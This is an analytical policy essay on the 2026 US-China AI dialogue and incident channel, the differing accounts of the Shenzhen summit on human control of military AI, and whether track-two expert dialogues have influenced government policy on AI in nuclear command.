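Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to revive the American-Chinese talks with a new round on AI safety, Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. In September, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng at a bank's offices in New York and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. The proposal did not cover chip export controls, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The two sides thus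 set aside, at least for this purpose, the dispute that had soured the Geneva talks.

Within a week, during Xi's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a standing dialogue and a channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what sort of incident would justify using the channel, or what one side would tell the other.

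ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) mentions that the visit also produced a plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces. In a false nuclear warning, the memorandum could matter more than the AI channel, because the officers on duty would not yet know whether software had caused the alarm and might not think of it as an AI incident.

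Whether the new dialogue has met depends on how one counts. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that a first AI dialogue had already taken place that September, as part of the trade consultations. This would explain why Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) promised a "next round" in November for a dialogue the governments had only just created. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson told the reporter to ask the responsible department, according to the financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*

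In November Bessent was still describing what the dialogue would do. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) lists an exchange of testing methods and the alert channel among the dialogue's tasks. The presidents then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither government's account of the meeting mentions a session of the dialogue, so the September exchange is the only one on record.

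### Two accounts of Shenzhen

The American account of what the presidents agreed comes from a television interview Bessent gave the next day. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's term for AI). He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

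China's published account is different. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It does not mention military decisions or claim that Trump agreed. Xi had said almost the same thing in September. A longer Chinese report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), says that Trump named super intelligence as a field for cooperation, alongside farm products and energy. It does not mention military decisions either, and none of the four Chinese officials it names as present is from the armed forces.

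The accounts do not contradict each other. Xi may have agreed to more than Beijing chose to publish, or Bessent may have heard a general remark as a military commitment. But the Chinese text does not mention weapons, which would make it hard for a Chinese officer to cite the agreement against an automated system. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

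Even on Bessent's account, the promise is looser than the Lima sentence of 2024. "Involved" is weaker than "control", since a person who merely confirms whatever the screen recommends is still involved. Bessent's wording also shifted within one interview, from any military decision to major operations. Every version covers a nuclear launch, but none covers a warning system that misreports an attack, unless putting an alarm on a screen counts as a military decision. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December, when they could put something in writing.

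### How ideas reach a ministry

Writers on track two call the movement of ideas from an unofficial dialogue into policy "transfer", and they treat it as a separate problem from whether the meeting itself went well. Herbert Kelman, a psychologist who ran workshops for Israelis and Palestinians, saw a tension in choosing participants, who have to be close enough to power to be heard at home but far enough from it to explore ideas freely. Participants who change their minds also face a difficulty when they return, because colleagues who were not there may suspect that the other side has won them over.

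The most obvious way for the meetings to influence governments was through briefings, such as those the five-power organisers gave to ambassadors in Geneva, or the fail-safe delegation's visits to officials in Beijing. A briefing shows that officials could have heard an idea, but it is weak evidence that they used it, because diplomats hear many people out as a courtesy.

People who change jobs can also carry ideas from dialogues into government, or from government into dialogues. Colin Kahl ran the Pentagon's policy office when it produced the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised human control, and only later led the American team in the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue. Someone who knew only that the dialogue and the government favoured the same principle could easily conclude that the dialogue had influenced the government, although the idea had reached government before Kahl led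 the delegation.

The influence of track-two meetings is easiest to trace when governments adopt language the meetings prepared. Officials who suddenly need a text, for example because a summit is three weeks away, may use one that experts have already debated. The text has to be ready early and suit the occasion. Peter Jones's Ottawa Dialogue has quietly passed many proposals to the Indian and Pakistani governments over the years, but few such occasions have arisen.

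### The claim about the 2023 summit

The boldest claim of influence for these meetings comes from a participant in the American-Chinese talks on testing, who told DefenseScoop that AI would not have reached the agenda of the 2023 Biden-Xi summit without track two.

There is some reason to think the meetings influenced governments. American and Chinese experts had been discussing military AI for about five years by the time of the summit, and some of them knew the officials who were preparing the summit. Governments would have found it harder to propose talks on a subject that nobody in either capital had already discussed. Participants may also know of conversations that were never made public.

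But other events were pushing in the same direction. ChatGPT had appeared a year earlier and made AI a subject for heads of government. Two weeks before the summit, China and the United States had both signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. Henry Kissinger had met Xi in Beijing that July, and in October he and the political scientist Graham Allison published an article urging the two countries to act together on AI's dangers. Kissinger was a private citizen by then, so even if an unofficial contact made the difference, it may have been his rather than one of these dialogues.

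"Would not have" is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, and it depends heavily on how likely AI was to come up anyway. Suppose the meetings raised the chance of AI reaching the agenda from 80 to 90 per cent. Then, given that it did reach the agenda, the chance that the meetings were necessary is

(90 − 80) ÷ 90 ≈ 11 per cent.

If the chance without the meetings had been only 30 per cent, the answer would be (90 − 30) ÷ 90, or about 67 per cent. Both figures assume that the meetings could not have made the subject less likely to come up. For AI in general, the first case seems closer to right, because AI was in the news all year.

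The baseline was surely lower for AI in nuclear decisions, a much less obvious subject for two presidents. But the promise of 2022 is a strong rival explanation. The Lima sentence of 2024 is close to a shortened version of that promise, without the clause on informing the decision, and American officials had been openly asking China to adopt the principle. If an expert dialogue had been the source, the sentence would probably contain something from the dialogue that was absent from the American position, but it doesn't.

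The dialogues may have mattered more on the Chinese side, where the government had to change its position more. Lonergan cites an official Chinese paper from 2021 that warned of strategic miscalculation and escalation from military AI. This was two years before the summit, so Beijing did not first learn of the danger through the summit's preparations. But the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue had already been running for two years by then, and a former vice foreign minister had helped lead the early rounds. The paper may reflect a concern that Beijing developed independently, or it may be an early effect of those meetings, and no public evidence shows which.

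Several kinds of evidence could show whether the meetings influenced governments. The most useful would be the drafting history of the summit agenda, showing who added AI, when, and what they had in front of them. Failing that, the recollection of an official who never attended a dialogue would be stronger evidence than a participant's, because participants naturally remember their own part. An unusual detail that appears first in an expert text and later in an official one would also help. Khrushchev's 1962 letter to Kennedy offers both an outsider's account and an unusual detail. He told Kennedy where the idea of automatic seismic stations came from, and the idea was odd enough that the two governments were unlikely to have thought of it separately.

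The incident channel of September 2026 is a more plausible example of track-two ideas reaching governments than the 2023 summit, because it followed similar proposals from the five-power experts and from Kahl. But hotlines between rivals date back to 1963, and officials in Washington could have thought of using one for AI on their own.

The choice of officials to lead the government dialogue is another reason to doubt that the track-two meetings influenced it. Bessent runs the Treasury and He Lifeng handles trade. China's commerce ministry announced the first exchange, and when a reporter asked the foreign ministry for the date, it referred them elsewhere. Most of the track-two experts came from defence and foreign policy, and their best contacts are presumably there too. They may have influenced the official dialogue through the White House or some other office, but a convenor who wants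 to shape it now should probably invite people who know the Treasury.

### The six cases side by side

The table covers only what might explain each dialogue's influence and omits the dialogues' arguments. "Traceable" means a public document or someone's account of events connects the dialogue to a later change.

| Case | Venue | Host or convenor | Officials present | Confidentiality | Product | Traceable effect |
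|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, Soviet and Russian contacts | London for the 1962 proposal; Moscow for many Perimeter interviews | Pugwash; no convenor for Blair and Yarynich | Scientists with government ties; mostly former officials later | Private meetings; the Pentagon's interviews stayed secret until 2009 | Seismic station proposal; articles and a book on Perimeter | Khrushchev cited Pugwash to Kennedy; the public learned of Perimeter |
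| Five-power roundtables | Caen, then Geneva | Indian and Swiss organisations, with a French region at first | Military officials at the last one | Summaries do not attribute views | Summaries and a policy brief | None public |
| Code of conduct and testing rules | Thailand; other venues undisclosed | Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue; probably INHR for the testing rules | Former officials | Discreet, with some later interviews | A code and 22 testing practices | One participant's claim about the 2023 summit |
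| Brookings and Tsinghua | Beijing, Munich, Italy, Dubai, Bali and online | One convenor from each side | Former officials; some Chinese members unnamed | Private talks, with published essays | Parallel glossaries, a crisis model and lists of measures | None confirmed |
| Fail-safe reviews | Beijing | Chinese host with regional and American partners | Chinese officials at the first two meetings | Private talks, with public summaries | A workplan and a statement by 75 people | No announced Chinese review |
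| India and Pakistan | Colombo, Manama, Istanbul, Copenhagen and others | Mostly European and Canadian organisations | Mainly retired officials and officers | Speakers usually unnamed | Essays, surveys and proposed agreements | None public on AI |

The 1962 meeting in London, which was not neutral ground, had the best-documented effect on governments. A proposal in a conference paper quickly reached Khrushchev. One of the two scientists behind it had worked for the British government, and Washington and Moscow were already negotiating on the subject. Those two facts seem to explain the speed much better than the location does.

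### Whether neutral ground made a difference

On a simple count, meetings at neutral venues influenced governments less than meetings elsewhere. The five-power roundtables in Geneva and the South Asian meetings have had no traceable effect on policy towards AI in nuclear systems, while the two clearest results came from meetings in London and Moscow.

That comparison is unfair because convenors choose a third country when relations are bad, and bad relations make influence harder wherever people meet. Indians and Pakistanis meeting in Bahrain during a freeze in official contact are unlikely to change policy as quickly as British scientists did in 1962. The test ban is also older, so historians have had six decades to open the archives on it, while the files on the Geneva roundtables are still closed.

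Comparing meetings within a series is a better way to judge the effect of venue, because the participants and subject stay roughly the same. But each time the venue changed, something else did too. The war in Ukraine makes it hard to compare Caen with Geneva, and the pandemic interrupted the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue soon after it left Beijing. That dialogue has since met mostly in third countries, with no obvious change in frankness.

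The fail-safe dialogue is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that neutral venues work best. Meeting in Beijing gave the Americans more access to current officials than they could have had at a neutral venue such as Geneva. Still, no one has announced a Chinese review resulting from the dialogue, so access to officials is evidently not enough either, and the officials must also want what the experts are offering.

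Official diplomacy also suggests that agreement doesn't depend on a neutral venue. The government talks of 2024 took place in neutral Geneva and stalled after one session, while the 2026 agreements came from meetings in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. Lima, where Biden and Xi made their nuclear statement, is a partial exception, but they were in Peru for a regional summit and had not picked it for its neutrality. This is weak evidence about whether track-two participants such as retired officers need neutral ground, because presidents can travel to a rival's capital without visa trouble or a suspicious employer.

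A neutral venue probably affects who can attend, but has little effect on what governments do afterwards. It should matter most for Indians and Pakistanis, whose governments make visits to each other's countries difficult, and for Russians since 2022. It should matter less for well-known Chinese and American experts, though Xiao's concern about researchers' future travel suggests this may be changing. Continuity seems at least as important as venue, because wherever it meets, a group that has met 14 times has agreed on what its terms mean and knows which members tend to exaggerate.

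A convenor could test whether the venue matters fairly cheaply by alternating between a neutral city and the two capitals while keeping the same invitation list and agenda. The convenor would record how many people decline, how many serving officials attend, and how often participants depart from their government's published position. Six or eight rounds would not prove much, but they would be better evidence than anything available now.

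### Deniability in practice

In practice, deniability protects governments more than participants. When George Shultz's State Department disowned a private initiative, the people running it suffered the consequences. The Russians who talked to Blair about Perimeter could not have counted on anyone in Moscow to defend them.

The Tsinghua team handles this by leaving some of its members unnamed, and most of the South Asian reports do not attribute remarks. Such rules probably make people franker, but they also remove the evidence that would show influence. An official who took a good idea from an unnamed Chinese colonel has good reason to present it as the ministry's own, and a convenor who could prove otherwise would break a confidence by doing so. Some of the blanks in the last column of the table may therefore represent dialogues that did influence governments. But a dialogue with no influence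 would leave the same blank, so funders should not treat secrecy as a sign that a dialogue is important.

Governments can preserve deniability without track-two talks. After Shenzhen, Beijing neither confirmed nor denied Bessent's account, so it can keep a military promise if that proves convenient, or point out that its own record contains none.

### Three objections

The former American official who described the testing talks to DefenseScoop assumed that somebody at every meeting was gathering intelligence. This is very likely true, since retired officers and weapons designers are attractive targets, and a friendly conversation about failures in warning software might reveal how to cause them.

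Defenders of the talks reply that learning about the other side is much of the point. The former officials whom Chow interviewed made this argument for the official talks, which they expected to show Washington China's advances and vulnerabilities. The argument holds for attitudes and procedures. Both countries are probably safer, for example, if Chinese experts learn that Americans check satellite warnings against radar. But it fails for technical weaknesses, which the other side could exploit, and Chinese officials who read the former officials' argument may be less eager to attend. Using invented countries and systems, as in the exercise about the dead pilot, is a sensible precaution because it lets participants discuss a fault without saying whether their own systems have it.

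Another objection is that experts from China or Russia cannot speak freely and will only repeat their government's line. Sometimes they surely do. But if a government controls what its experts say, their agreement to a text is evidence that the government can tolerate it, which is more than an independent scholar's signature would show. Chinese experts helped to write 22 detailed testing practices although Beijing had declined to sign the American declaration on military AI. Either they had some freedom, or somebody above them did not mind.

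Outsiders cannot easily get an honest account of a country's failures from its controlled experts. Americans can learn something about the Chinese debate from Sun Chenghao's view that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic, but they cannot learn from it whether a Chinese warning centre has ever had a false alarm. A dialogue that depends on such admissions will get little from participants who could lose their jobs for making them, and American participants with security clearances are not free to make them either.

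The objection that talk takes the place of action is the hardest to answer. Participants enjoy meetings, funders can count them, and a government under pressure can point to them. In December 2023 the five-power experts recommended a joint declaration on human control, and three years later the five governments have not issued one. But it is difficult to name anything a government would have done if the experts had not met. Official American-Chinese talks on AI lapsed for two years while unofficial ones continued, and nobody has suggested that the unofficial talks caused the lapse.

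The better reply to this objection is to make failures easy to see. The fail-safe dialogue published a workplan with dated items, so anyone can see that the third meeting took place and that the joint government statement was not issued. Most of the other dialogues have addressed their recommendations to governments in general, without setting dates or making anyone in particular responsible if nothing happens. A convenor could start each round by returning to the old list, saying which items had progressed, and dropping those that had not.

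### Working alongside official talks

Now that the two governments have a dialogue of their own, unofficial experts could interfere with it. A Chinese official who hears one definition of an AI incident from Bessent and another from a former Pentagon official may wonder which is the American position. This was Shultz's complaint. If organizers told both governments in advance what a meeting would discuss, they would avoid much of the confusion but lose some independence.

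There is plenty of work that officials are unlikely to do soon, including deciding what the new channel is for. The experts could take 20 invented events, from a stray drone to a false missile warning, and ask an American and a Chinese group separately which ones justify a call. Where the two lists differ, the governments would learn of a misunderstanding before a crisis. The same groups could rehearse the calls, with someone playing an officer who is not allowed to answer until the leadership has met.

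Experts can also discuss what the official texts leave out. The American and Chinese statements of 2026 do not mention nuclear warning or the briefing, and a dialogue led by Treasury and commerce officials is unlikely to start with either. Governments could let former officers compare how each country would label an AI-generated assessment for a leader, without naming any system. India and Pakistan have no official talks on AI in nuclear command, so the unofficial meetings are still the only ones they have.

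The unofficial groups' remaining advantage is durability. The official dialogue depends on the two leaders getting on, and the United States tightened its chip restrictions in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. China broke off nuclear arms control talks in 2024 over arms for Taiwan, and could break off this dialogue too. The unofficial groups would still be able to meet, provided their members could get visas and funding. They would be more useful then if, while the official talks were going well, they had kept a record of what the officials agreed and what each side thought the words meant.
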